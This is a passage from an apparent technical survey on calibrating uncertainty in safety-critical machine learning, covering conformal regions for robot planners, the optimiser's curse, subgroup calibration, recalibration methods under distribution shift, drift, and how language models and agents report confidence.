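The guarantee covers one prediction, but a path depends on many predictions. If a planner looks nine steps ahead with a 90% region at each step, and misses are independent, all nine regions are right only 39% of the time. Without independence, the guarantee drops to 10%, because the nine 10% miss rates could add up to 90%. One solution is to treat each recorded trajectory as a single case and use its largest error. The radius then applies to the whole trajectory, but this requires at least 9 complete trajectories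 for a 90% guarantee and 999 for 99.9%.

A robot's own behaviour can also break the assumption of exchangeable data. Suppose the engineers recorded the 99 cases while the robot kept 1.5 metres away from people. With the new regions, the planner lets the robot pass at half a metre, and people start to jump aside. Their movements are harder to predict than those in the recordings, so coverage falls. Recording new cases would correct the radius, but the new radius would change the robot's paths again.

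### Predicting the chance of staying safe from camera images

Some controllers steer directly from camera images and never compute a position that a region could surround. For such systems, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, trained networks to predict the chance that the system will be safe a given number of frames later. They used two simulations and one physical vehicle. A simulated racing car had to be on the track, a simulated cart had to keep a pole within 6 degrees of vertical, and a small "donkey car" had to be in its lane. Recalibration on separate data gave these results for their simplest network at the longest horizons:

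| System | Frames ahead | ECE before | ECE after | Unsafe cases labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 30 | 0.739 | 0.006 | 34% |
| Racing car | 180 | 0.139 | 0.009 | 54% |
| Donkey car | 90 | 0.280 | 0.075 | 43% |

Some of the initial error may come from the training data, which the researchers balanced to contain equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases. This balancing shifts a network's probabilities away from the true rates.

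The last column shows the same network's errors when it gives a yes-or-no answer. The racing car's probabilities were off by less than 1 percentage point on average after recalibration, but the network had labelled more than half of the unsafe cases as safe. A controller that relied on those answers would often fail to react in unsafe cases.

Mao and colleagues then used conformal prediction to put a margin around each probability. They sorted the predictions into bins with equal numbers of cases, drew M random groups from each bin, and measured the gap in each group between the average predicted chance of safety and the share of cases that were actually safe. The bin's margin is the gap with rank ⌈(M + 1) × 0.95⌉ when the M gaps are sorted from smallest to largest. On test data, the gap fell within the margin 96.2% of the time for the racing car, 96.1% for the cart and 98.5% for the donkey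 car. The margins averaged 9 percentage points for the racing car, 4 for the cart and 6 for the donkey car, so a predicted 80% for the racing car becomes roughly 71% to 89%.

These margins apply to averages over groups, not to a single moment of driving. The groups also come from one fixed set of cases, so drawing more groups adds no evidence about other tracks.

Some of the predictors forecast future images, which a second network then classifies as safe or unsafe. The system can therefore produce images unlike those the second network was trained on. For the racing car, this network classified 0.4% of unsafe situations as safe on normal images, but 53% on 500 forecast images that differed strongly from its training data. Adjusting the network to each image, without new labels, reduced the 53% error rate to 7%. The adjustment works by making the network's outputs more consistent and more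 confident, so anyone who uses its probabilities should recheck their calibration.

### Regions that depend on the ground ahead

Marques and Berenson simulated a robot that drives across normal and slippery ground. Its motion model is correct on normal ground, but on slippery ground the robot moves 1.3 times as far as the model predicts. They compared four ways of drawing 90% regions. The first used the model's own regions without calibration, and the second enlarged all of them by a single conformal factor. The other two used a separate factor for each group of situations, grouped by speed, planned acceleration, and either the robot's location or what its camera showed. The camera method used data only from other maps, while the single factor and the location method needed data from the test map.

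In the table, the smallest region of the same shape that would reach 90% coverage has a volume of 1. The ranges are for four maps, with 30 runs on each.

| Method | Coverage, normal | Coverage, slippery | Volume, normal | Volume, slippery | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 90% | 6% | 1.0 | 0.02 | 12 of 120 |
| Single factor | 100% | 62–72% | 41–53 | 0.7–0.9 | 0 of 120 |
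| Factors by location | 91% | 93–94% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 120 of 120 |
| Factors by camera view | 91% | 91–94% | 1.0–1.1 | 1.1–1.2 | 120 of 120 |

Without calibration, the robot picked up too much speed on slippery ground and often crashed. It did even worse with the single factor, which made its regions on normal ground far too large. Every path the planner tried overlapped an obstacle, so the collision penalty applied to all of them and no longer helped it choose. The robot then headed for its goal and hit obstacles on the way. Regions that are too large can therefore also cause collisions, unless the planner has a safe action for when no path is clear.

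The volumes make the regions seem more oversized than they are. The robot's state has four dimensions, two for position and two for velocity, so a region with 46 times the necessary volume is only about 2.6 times as long as necessary in each dimension. Reports should give the number of dimensions along with the volume.

The guarantee behind the two successful methods covers only the next step. The planner looked nine steps ahead, and for later steps it had to use a map built along the way instead of camera images, so Marques and Berenson make no claim about the safety of whole paths. They also assume that the robot detects obstacles perfectly and that ice is equally slippery on every map.

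Coverage was measured on a regular grid of positions, speeds and accelerations. A planner instead picks the actions with the best predicted outcomes, and these may be the ones where the model is wrong.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose ten paths are equally good, and the model's estimate of each path's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the path with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error in its favor. On average, that path looks 1.54 standard deviations better than it is. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, takes this figure from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. With three paths, the average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations. Marques and Berenson's planner sampled 2,048 candidates at every step, and the highest-rated of that many equally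 good paths would look about 3.4 standard deviations too good on average if the errors were independent.

The proof does not assume a normal distribution. The chosen path's estimate is at least as high as the truly best path's, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best path's error. The best path's error averages zero, so the chosen path's error averages zero or more.

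Real differences between the options reduce the effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for bell-shaped values and errors:

average overestimate = (1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the factor for the number of options (1.54 for ten). If real differences and errors both have a variance of 1, then h² is 0.5, σ is 1.41 and the overestimate is 1.09. The chosen path looks 2.18 better than the average path but is only 1.09 better. Picking it was sensible, but a safety margin based on 2.18 would be too thin.

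A planner that minimises the predicted risk of collision tends to choose paths whose risk the model underestimates. This happens when the model's errors differ between paths. Errors that all paths share do not affect the choice. For example, if a model predicts that the whole road is drier than it is, every path looks too good by a similar amount.

Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards the average before choosing. In the example, halving the distance from the average turns 2.18 into the correct 1.09. Ben-Haim objects that how far to move them depends on how much the options really differ, which the analyst may not know.

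### Calibrated on all options, overconfident on the chosen ones

Estimates corrected in this way are calibrated, but calibration removes the curse only if each estimate already reflects what can be learned about the situation from the other options' estimates. An ordinary calibration test doesn't check this.

Suppose a planner compares ten paths in each of 100 scenes and takes the one that a model predicts is most likely to be safe. In each of 80 ordinary scenes, the model gives one path a 99% chance of being safe and the other nine 90%. In each of 20 icy scenes, it gives one path 90% and the other nine 40%. Of the 740 paths given 90%, 720 are in ordinary scenes, and 656 of those are safe. The other 20 are in icy scenes, and 10 of those are safe. In total, 666 of the 740 paths are safe, so the model is perfectly calibrated at 90%.

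The planner never uses a 90% path in an ordinary scene, because a 99% path is available. It uses a 90% path in each of the 20 icy scenes, and half of those paths are unsafe. For the 90% paths that the robot follows, the model's confidence is therefore 40 percentage points too high.

In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect in a language model that checks answers. When the researchers scored answers one by one, those given 80–90% confidence were right 92% of the time. When they took the highest-scoring of 32 candidates, answers with the same stated confidence were right only 78% of the time. They then recalibrated using information about how the system selects its answers, which brought confidence to within 2.7 percentage points of accuracy across 184 settings.

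A good test score for the model does not protect against this. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using data constructed so that no assignment could do better than chance. The usual method, in which a model predicts the results of its own recommendations, predicted about 60% more employment. The paper shows that such false gains can occur even when the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated on past data. Choosing with one half of the data and evaluating with the other doesn't always help, because models fitted to both halves can share the same systematic errors. They recommend evaluating a policy on real outcomes, using cases in which random assignment happened to match what the policy would have chosen.

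The equivalent for a robot is to compare predicted and actual results for the plans it carries out. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) did this for several planners that use a learned model. All of them overestimated their reward, by 2.1 to 2.2 units when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.4 to 2.6 when planning 30. But selection may not be the main cause. According to the paper, some optimism was expected from the way the value estimates were trained. A planner that searched more aggressively was also not clearly more optimistic than one that sampled at random.

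Engineers can also limit the search. The planner in *Back on Track* (2026) considers only actions close to those the robot's usual controller would take, because implausible actions put the model in unfamiliar situations, where it makes errors that the search can exploit. According to the paper, this reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Another approach, described in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), is to evaluate each plan with several plausible models and choose the plan with the best average result. A plan that looks good because of one model's error will usually look worse in the others, unless all the models lack the same data.

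### Safety critics that also estimate their uncertainty

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The optimiser's curse is a particular concern here because training keeps pushing the robot towards new actions. Some systems add a safety critic, a network that estimates the risk that an action will lead to a safety violation later. If the estimated risk is too high, a recovery controller takes over. But the critic may have been trained on little data about a new action and still estimate its risk as low.

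*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) uses a critic that estimates both risk and its own epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from lack of data. The recovery controller takes over if either estimate exceeds its threshold. On one task, the uncertainty threshold was a variance of 0.45 on the log-odds scale. At that level, one standard deviation either side of a 30% risk estimate spans 18% to 46%. The system runs two critics and uses the higher risk and the higher uncertainty, to counter the tendency to pick underestimated risks.

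They tested the system on two simulated tasks (pulling a block out of a stack and fitting a nut onto a peg) and on a real robot arm that plugged in a USB connector. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per training run.

| Recovery starts when | Block | Nut | USB (real robot) | USB success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 270 | 450 | 56 | 71% |
| Risk is high | 234 | 360 | 32 | 66% |
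| Risk or uncertainty is high | 154 | 310 | 15 | 83% |

Adding uncertainty reduced unsafe events by 23.5% across the three tasks. Uncertainty alone led to more unsafe events than risk alone, which is plausible because a critic can predict danger with little uncertainty. The robot also learned the USB task better with the rule that combined risk and uncertainty, despite the extra caution.

The USB results come from only three training runs of three hours each, and Shithil and Liu offer no formal guarantee. When they made the surroundings unfamiliar by adding distracting objects and moving the cables, the share of unsafe attempts that the critic detected fell from 82% to 57%, even though its expected calibration error rose only from 0.07 to 0.09.

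## Conditions and groups where average calibration fails

Suppose a car draws regions that should contain a pedestrian's next position 90% of the time. By day, which makes up 90% of its driving, the regions contain that position 95% of the time. At dusk, the other 10%, they contain it only 45% of the time. Overall coverage is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%,

exactly as intended. But at dusk the pedestrian is outside the region more often than inside it, and more than half of all misses (5.5 of every 10) happen then.

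Conformal prediction's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it is also an average over cases. If the errors follow a bell curve and the regions have the same width in both conditions, errors are about 3.3 times as large at dusk as by day. Engineers could reach 90% in each condition by making the regions 16% narrower by day and 2.8 times their original width at dusk, but they would first have to suspect that dusk is different.

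### Calibration within groups

A model is calibrated within a group g if, for every stated risk p,

P(Y = 1 | stated risk = p, group = g) = p.

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a fixed list. A group can be a set of people, such as women over 70, or an operating condition, such as dusk. Groups may overlap, so one patient can belong to the groups for women, smokers and women who smoke. Ten yes-or-no features define 20 groups, and adding the groups defined by pairs of features brings the total to 200.

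Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, measure multicalibration by dividing each group into bins by stated risk. For each combination of group and bin, they calculate

(share of all cases in the combination) × |event rate − average stated risk|,

and report the largest value. For safety work, the first factor is a problem because it shrinks the errors of small groups. If motorcyclists make up 1% of cases and the stated risk is 40 percentage points too low for all of them, this adds up to only 0.004. A safety test should report the gap itself, along with the number of cases behind it.

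Like the maximum calibration error, the largest gap is partly due to chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a 30% risk to 400 people in each of 20 separate groups, the largest of the 20 gaps will average about 5 percentage points. Dai and colleagues found the same effect in their simulations, where even the true probabilities had a positive multicalibration error in two of the three settings. A tester who searches many groups therefore needs either a stricter standard of evidence for each gap or fresh data to confirm the largest one.

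### Why nobody can verify calibration for every input

The strictest requirement is that the stated risk be right for every single input x:

P(Y = 1 | input = x) = stated risk for x.

Medical statisticians call this strong calibration and describe it as a utopia. A test set normally contains each photograph once, with one outcome, so it cannot show whether the risk stated for each photograph is correct, a problem that Dwork and colleagues described. If 300 of 1,000 photographs with a stated risk of 30% show the disease, the true risk may have been 30% for each, or 100% for those 300 and 0% for the others. Testing a million new photographs would not show which is true. An analyst can make progress only by assuming that similar photographs have similar risks, which again puts them into groups.

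Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by inventing the cases. They wrote programs that generate short memos, for example about a company's debts, and determine the outcome partly from facts the memo leaves out, so they know the exact probability of the outcome for each memo. Such data are useful for comparing methods but cannot show that a medical model is right about a particular patient.

Prediction intervals have the same limit. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) note in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* that no method can use finite data to guarantee coverage at every input, so they report coverage in the worst group as a practical substitute.

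### A certification test that uses subgroups

Valentin's thesis, *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2022, online 2024), turns this compromise into a pass-or-fail procedure. Its example is a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a camera image. The network gives a probability distribution for each quantity it estimates, such as the distance from the centre line.

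Valentin first shows why an overall test isn't enough. In the example, an input x takes values from 1 to 5, with 3 the most common and 1 and 5 rare. The true outcome follows a normal distribution with mean x − 3 and variance 1. A model that ignores the input always predicts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. Its 90% intervals contain the outcome about 98% of the time at x = 3 but only 63% of the time at x = 1 and x = 5. Overall coverage is still close to 90%.

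The procedure has four steps:

1. Check calibration on all cases. For every probability p, the model's interval for p must contain the true value in a share of at least p, with a 10% margin.
2. Check the spread. For each case, take the probability that the model gave to values below the true one. If the predictions are right, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. A higher variance means that the predictions are too narrow, and again there is a 10% margin.
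3. Repeat both checks in subgroups defined by meaningful features, such as the time of day. With about 10,000 cases in a subgroup, a perfectly calibrated model fails a check less than 1% of the time.
4. Count the failures, and reject the model if a perfectly calibrated one would have had less than a 0.1% chance of failing so often.

Valentin doesn't ask for calibration at every input, since some outcomes depend on things that no camera can see.

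The subgroup checks would show that the car's regions fail at dusk, but the final count might not reject the model. With 100 checks, a perfectly calibrated model should fail about one, and the rule rejects a model only at the sixth failure. Dusk might account for only two of the checks, so the model could fail both badly and still pass, because a severe failure counts the same as a narrow one due to chance. Engineers who have written a hazard statement about dusk should require the model to pass the dusk checks, regardless of its other results.

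The margin is also wide enough that a 95% interval could pass while containing the true value only about 85% of the time, which is three times as many misses as stated. The checks test only for overconfidence, because Valentin assumes that excessive caution is tolerable. That assumption is reasonable for an aircraft that can abandon a landing, but a car that brakes for a poster can also cause a crash.

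Collecting 10,000 cases of a rare condition is hard. If dusk makes up 10% of driving, engineers need about 100,000 randomly chosen cases to get 10,000 at dusk, or they have to collect data at dusk deliberately. Successive video frames of one pedestrian don't count as separate cases.

### Recalibrating a finished model

If a test finds miscalibration, the cheapest remedy is to leave the network alone and adjust its output. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a number T before applying softmax. In the notation used earlier for softmax, as Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, explains, the adjusted probability is

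p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Developers choose the T that gives the best log score on labelled cases they didn't use for training. Confidence falls when T is above 1 and rises when it is below 1. For example, a network gave the scooter rider raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for pedestrian, cyclist and car. With T = 1, the probability of "pedestrian" is 94%. With T = 2, dividing them by 2 changes the scores to 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probability falls to 74%.

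The adjustment takes seconds to calculate and never changes which class has the highest probability. But every input gets the same T, whether the training data contained thousands of similar images or none. If T = 2 is right for familiar traffic, the scooter rider gets a confidence of 74% because that level was right for pedestrians.

Temperature scaling can also fail on familiar data. The detector at dusk gave a 10% risk in scenes with dark clothing and a 40% risk in scenes with a poster, although the scenes with dark clothing were far more likely to contain a pedestrian. A temperature of 2 changes these risks to 25% and 45%, and higher temperatures move both towards 50%. The order of the two risks stays the same, so no temperature makes the car brake for the pedestrians and drive past the posters.

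Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed at that level, but if a higher level has a lower frequency than the one below it, both get their combined frequency. It can therefore correct a model that is too confident at one level and too cautious at another. For the 200 dusk scenes, 50 of which contained a pedestrian, it would merge the two levels and give every scene a 25% risk. These estimates are perfectly calibrated on these scenes, but they fall below the car's 30% braking threshold, so the car would not brake for the posters or the pedestrians and would hit the pedestrians.

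Isotonic regression needs more labelled data than temperature scaling. If the highest level contains only 20 cases and the model was right in all of them, isotonic regression outputs 100%, although the true rate could be as low as 86%. Like temperature scaling, it assumes that a given score means the same on new data as on the old.

### Methods that look for missing knowledge

Other methods are designed to give higher uncertainty when the training data contain little information about an input. This is epistemic uncertainty, which neither kind of recalibration measures.

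**Monte Carlo dropout.** Many networks use dropout, which randomly switches off some of their units during training. Monte Carlo dropout continues this after training, running the same input through the network many times with different units off and averaging the probabilities. If the answers vary a lot, uncertainty is high. Developers train only one network, but each input may need dozens of runs, which is difficult for a car that has a tenth of a second to process each frame. The runs also share most of the network's learned weights, so they can all produce the same wrong answer.

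To build a deep ensemble, developers train several networks from different random starting points and average their predictions. If five networks give the scooter rider probabilities of 94%, 80%, 55%, 40% and 31% for "pedestrian", the ensemble gives 60%. Separately trained networks tend to disagree more than repeated runs of a single network. *VOLTA* (2026) reports that the original work on deep ensembles found them much better than Monte Carlo dropout on unfamiliar examples. Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one. They also learn from the same data, so if every scooter in those data has the label "pedestrian", all five will give that wrong label with high confidence.

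**Evidential networks.** These output a distribution over the possible class probabilities, known as a Dirichlet distribution, in a single run. In a common version, the network gives each of K classes an amount of evidence e_k, and

p_k = (e_k + 1) / (total evidence + K), uncertainty = K / (total evidence + K).

With three classes and evidence of 27, 0 and 0, the leading class gets a probability of 93% and the uncertainty is 0.1. With no evidence, each class gets 33% and the uncertainty is 1. The method takes little compute, but the evidence is the output of a network trained on familiar data, and the formula does not force it towards zero for an object missing from those data.

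**Distance-aware models.** A distance-aware model is less confident the further an input lies from the training data. The classic example is the Gaussian process, which predicts from similar past cases and widens its intervals where there are none. The exact calculation takes a thousand times as long with ten times the data, so developers usually attach an approximate version to the end of a network. This version measures distance between the network's internal representations of the images rather than the images themselves. If the network represents a scooter rider the same way as a pedestrian, the distance is small and the model's confidence does not drop. Valentin's framework includes a test for this problem, called feature collapse, in which developers withhold part of the training data and check whether the network still separates it from the rest.

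### The 2019 benchmark

These methods are hard to compare in theory, so Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google (2019) tested them under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained networks on images, text and online advertising data, then made the test data less and less like the training data. For photographs, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. They also tested networks on unrelated inputs, such as letters for a network trained on handwritten digits.

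Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the shift grew. Methods that were better calibrated on familiar data were usually no better calibrated on shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary and slightly distorted test photographs, but its calibration error rose sharply under stronger distortion. On the shifted advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

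Deep ensembles did best on most measures. For photographs, Monte Carlo dropout came next, ahead of temperature scaling, which still beat the uncorrected network. Five networks gave most of the benefit of an ensemble of 50. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better under medium or strong distortion, so the gain didn't come just from having more units.

The ranking was different on handwritten digits, where the best method was stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution for each weight in the network. That method was hard to get working on larger problems. The distortions were also artificial, such as computer-generated blur, and a hospital's new scanner would change images in a different way.

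### What newer benchmarks confirm and revise

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, used real shifts instead, such as a different mammography scanner, different staining of tissue samples and photographs from other places. They trained 420 models for eight tasks. Ensembles of three models were again better calibrated than single models, on both familiar and shifted data.

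Temperature scaling did better than in 2019 when pictures of textures, unrelated to the task, made up about 10% of the data used to choose T. It was then at least as good as a more complicated method designed for shifts. However, calibration on familiar data often got worse, probably because the added pictures lower confidence in general. Adding them also worsened the calibration of ensembles, for which calibrating each network in the ordinary way before averaging worked best.

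The largest change since 2019 is in the model that training starts from. Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers built on foundation models, which are large networks already trained on huge datasets, were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch. This held on both familiar and shifted data and with every correction method. Ensembles of such models gave the best results overall.

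Severe shifts affect calibration differently from mild ones. Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, using intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. They compared results on familiar data, under a mild shift where the new cases still overlapped the old, and under a severe shift. In the severe case, a model might have to predict the strength of concrete older than any specimen in its data, or the life of an engine with a new kind of fault.

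On familiar data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases in every dataset. Under the hard shift, average coverage was between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval. The researchers found no consistent ranking of the methods, but with only seven datasets they could easily have missed a modest one. Improvements from tuning on familiar data had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under the hard shift, which supports the main finding of 2019.

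Each kind of method failed in its own way:

- Intervals from decision trees stopped changing beyond the range of the training data.
- Gaussian processes sometimes reached full coverage, but only with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of the quantity. The choice of formula for similarity moved their coverage by up to 47 percentage points in either direction.
- Ensembles gave larger uncertainties to the cases with larger errors, as they should, but the uncertainties were too small.

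The remaining method gives more weight to recorded cases that resemble the new ones, and returns no usable interval if there are too few similar cases. Under the hard shift it returned no usable interval 85% of the time on average. That could be the right behaviour for a system with a safe fallback. But its intervals covered only 67% of the few concrete cases for which it did return a usable one.

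The two benchmarks don't really conflict. Mammograms from a new scanner still look much like those from older ones, so what separately trained networks have learned still applies, and combining their predictions can help. But no set of networks can learn from data on young concrete alone how strong it will be years later. An ensemble is therefore a good choice for moderate shifts that engineers have tested, but it is weak evidence of safety outside the range of the training data.

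Satellite images of cloud-covered land are the intermediate case. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models under increasingly heavy cloud and found that temperature scaling left the calibration error essentially unchanged, while ensembles helped partly. An approximate Gaussian process at the end of the network roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, at similar accuracy, but no method restored calibration.

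*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) recommends comparing methods under the same computing budget, because much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes from extra training.

### Calibration can decline while ranking improves

A model's uncertainty estimates can still help identify its worst predictions on unfamiliar data, even when the size of those estimates is wrong. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) tracked models that predict the properties of materials from the positions of their atoms. As training continued, the models got better at assigning high uncertainty to their worst predictions on unfamiliar materials, but the size of the stated uncertainty became less accurate. Pretraining on less exact data that is easier to produce sped up both changes. On one kind of unfamiliar data, calibration error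 was about 80 with pretraining and 100 rounds of further training, compared with 14 after 300 rounds without pretraining.

Such a model may improve for a handover rule with a tuned threshold, which needs only the ranking, but get worse for a planner that uses the predicted variance to set its distance from an obstacle.

Ordinary classifiers can also lose calibration during training. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) found that networks were better calibrated early in training and became overconfident later. Its remedy is to keep a copy of the early network and penalise the final one if its predictions move too far from the copy's. Across eight models and six datasets, this gave better calibration than competing methods.

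### Warming up a network with random noise

In *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, Cheon and Paik (2024) trace overconfidence back even further, to before a network has seen any data. They found that a network with random weights, the usual starting point for training, is already too confident. With ten classes, it should give each a probability of about 10%, but it often gives some classes much more.

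The proposed remedy is a short warm-up. The network receives images of pure noise with random labels, so it can learn only that every class is equally likely. Its confidence settles near 10% before normal training begins. The warmed-up networks had lower calibration error at every network depth and training-set size tested, and the benefit was largest for deep networks trained on little data. When networks trained on animals and vehicles were given photographs of house numbers, the warmed-up ones were much less confident, which made unfamiliar images easier to detect.

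The method is attractive because it needs no extra labels and no extra computation when the network runs. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in April 2026, and KAIST's *AI Learns to Say "I'm Not Sure"* says it should be useful for nearly all deep-learning models. But the evidence in the preprint comes only from networks of two to six layers and small images, with no real application, as Cheon and Paik acknowledge. Many developers now start from a foundation model, which no longer has its random starting weights, so they couldn't use the warm-up without repeating the expensive original training.

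### Which hazard statements each method can support

A method supports a hazard statement if testing under the stated triggering condition could show that the method prevents the wrong estimate. Few methods can support a statement whose triggering condition nobody has identified.

| Method | Can support, if tests confirm it | Cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | "In daylight traffic, confidence is too high throughout, so the car hands over too late" | "At dusk, the risk is too low for pedestrians and too high for posters" |
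| Isotonic regression | "On scans from this hospital, high risks are too high and low risks are right, so doctors overtreat" | The same statement for a scanner that is missing from the calibration data |
| Monte Carlo dropout | "In fog, the network is too sure of one answer", if its runs disagree in fog | "The network is sure of a wrong label for a new kind of vehicle", if all runs agree |
| Deep ensembles | "With a new scanner, confidence in 'benign' is too high", after tests on that scanner | Any statement about a gap in the data that all the networks share |
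| Evidential networks | "In heavy rain, the network has little evidence but a high confidence", after tests in rain | "An unknown object gets a high confidence", without tests on withheld objects |
| Distance-aware models | "In a scene unlike the training data, confidence is too high, so the car keeps its speed" | "On ice that the camera cannot see, the predicted stopping distance is too short" |
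| Noise warm-up | "A small classifier trained on few images is too sure about unrelated ones" | The same statement for a large pretrained model |

Distance-aware models come closest to covering unidentified conditions, because they become less certain on any input unlike their training data. An engineer would still have to withhold several known conditions from training, one at a time, and check that the model's uncertainty rises for each. This test would not cover changes that leave the image the same.

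### Drift over time

A model that passes every test at launch can lose its calibration later. Suppose a hospital model correctly predicts that a group of patients has a 20% risk of dying after an operation. Surgical care then improves, and the odds of death fall by 10% a year. After five years, the odds are 0.9⁵, or 59%, of what they were, and the true risk is 13%. If the model still predicts 20% and doctors cancel operations when the predicted risk is above 15%, they are now turning away patients who should have surgery. The model's ranking of patients, and therefore its AUROC, may not have changed.

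Drift has several causes, which call for different remedies. The inputs may change, as when a city fills with electric scooters. The relation between input and outcome may change, as in the surgical example. Or an outcome may become more or less common. A distance-aware model can detect the scooters but not the improvement in surgery, because the patients look the same as before. Detecting that change requires new outcomes, which for a prediction of ten-year risk are not complete until ten years later. The model may have drifted further by then.

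Researchers often simulate drift instead of observing it. Ovadia and colleagues simulated it in online advertising data by replacing a growing share of the categories with random ones, as if old products had disappeared and new ones had arrived. Ensembles were generally best, but dropout had better Brier scores once more than 60% of the categories had changed. Lawal and colleagues included a real case, a low-cost air-quality sensor whose test data run from autumn into winter. The weighted conformal method in their study cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, which ageing or cold may cause in a sensor.

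Recalibrating on recent data corrects drift that has already happened. How often to recalibrate depends on how fast the error grows, which is measured by monitoring the model in operation.

### When only the outcome's frequency changes

One kind of shift has an exact correction. Suppose a disease is rarer in a new hospital, but patients with the disease look the same as before, and so do patients without it. Let π₀ be the share of patients with the disease in the old data and π the share in the new hospital. Flores and colleagues give the correction, which in terms of odds is

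new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

For example, a model developed at a university hospital where 20% of patients have the disease might be used at a district hospital where 5% do. A predicted risk of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.43. The correction multiplies these odds by 0.053/0.25 = 0.21, which gives odds of 0.09 and a risk of 8%. If doctors treat patients whose risk is above 10%, they would treat this patient only if they used the uncorrected risk.

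The same formula can correct a model whose developers balanced the training data so that half of the cases had the disease. Here π₀ is 50% and π is the real rate of the disease.

The formula supports a hazard statement such as "in a hospital where the disease is rarer, the stated risk is too high, so doctors treat healthy patients". It requires a model that was originally calibrated, and it assumes that patients at the two hospitals differ only in how common the disease is. But a district hospital may also see the disease at an earlier stage, when it is harder to recognise, and the hospitals that use Epic's sepsis model differ in more than how common sepsis is. Flores and colleagues add that the assumption suits diagnosis, where an existing disease causes the symptoms, but not predictions of future events, where blood pressure, for example, helps to cause a later stroke.

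The correction also requires knowing the new rate. If the district hospital knows only that between 3% and 8% of its patients have the disease, the corrected risk in the example could be anywhere from 5% to 13%. The treatment threshold of 10% is in that range, so the hospital would have to measure its own rate before using the model for this decision.

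## Language models and agents that state their own confidence

A language model can write its confidence next to its answer, as in "Paris, 95%". It produces both as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the 95% need not match any probability inside the network. Developers can also measure confidence in other ways, and the results often disagree. This matters most for agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps by running commands, clicking on a screen or calling other software.

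### Four sources of a confidence signal

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model would write exactly that text, not the probability that the answer is true. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all mean the same thing. A model that splits its probability among them looks unsure even if it never gets the fact wrong. Length also lowers the product, since 100 tokens with a probability of 99% each give 37%. Many companies don't show their customers token probabilities.

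A stated percentage is easy to get from any model. It is the number the model writes when asked, so the wording of the request affects it. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models for their confidence in the same fixed answers, using differently worded prompts with equivalent meanings. The stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and it crossed an 80% threshold for 4% to 9% of the answers.

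Developers can also estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. Agreement is a guide to correctness only if the model's errors vary. On 100 trivia questions, the two models Meyer and colleagues tested made nine and eight errors. Three further answers all repeated the error in four of the nine cases and two of the eight. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. The comparison puts that method at a disadvantage because three extra answers allow only four levels of agreement. All these figures are imprecise because the models made so few errors.

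The fourth source is a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity. Developers train it on questions with known answers to predict whether the model will be right. It measures whatever in that activity correlated with correct answers on those questions, and it requires access to the network's internals.

### How reward training distorts the signals

Developers train many current models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, a model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.6 points whether it writes "60%" or "99%" beside its answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that calibration does not emerge from such a reward and needs its own training signal. Adding a Brier term to the reward provides that signal, but the paper found that the stated confidences still clustered on a few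 values, and that right and wrong answers shared those values. If nearly every answer is marked "95%", a confidence threshold cannot separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found similar clusters at high values. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model already writes. Supervised training on confidence before reinforcement learning flattened the clusters and lowered expected calibration error (ECE), with little change in accuracy.

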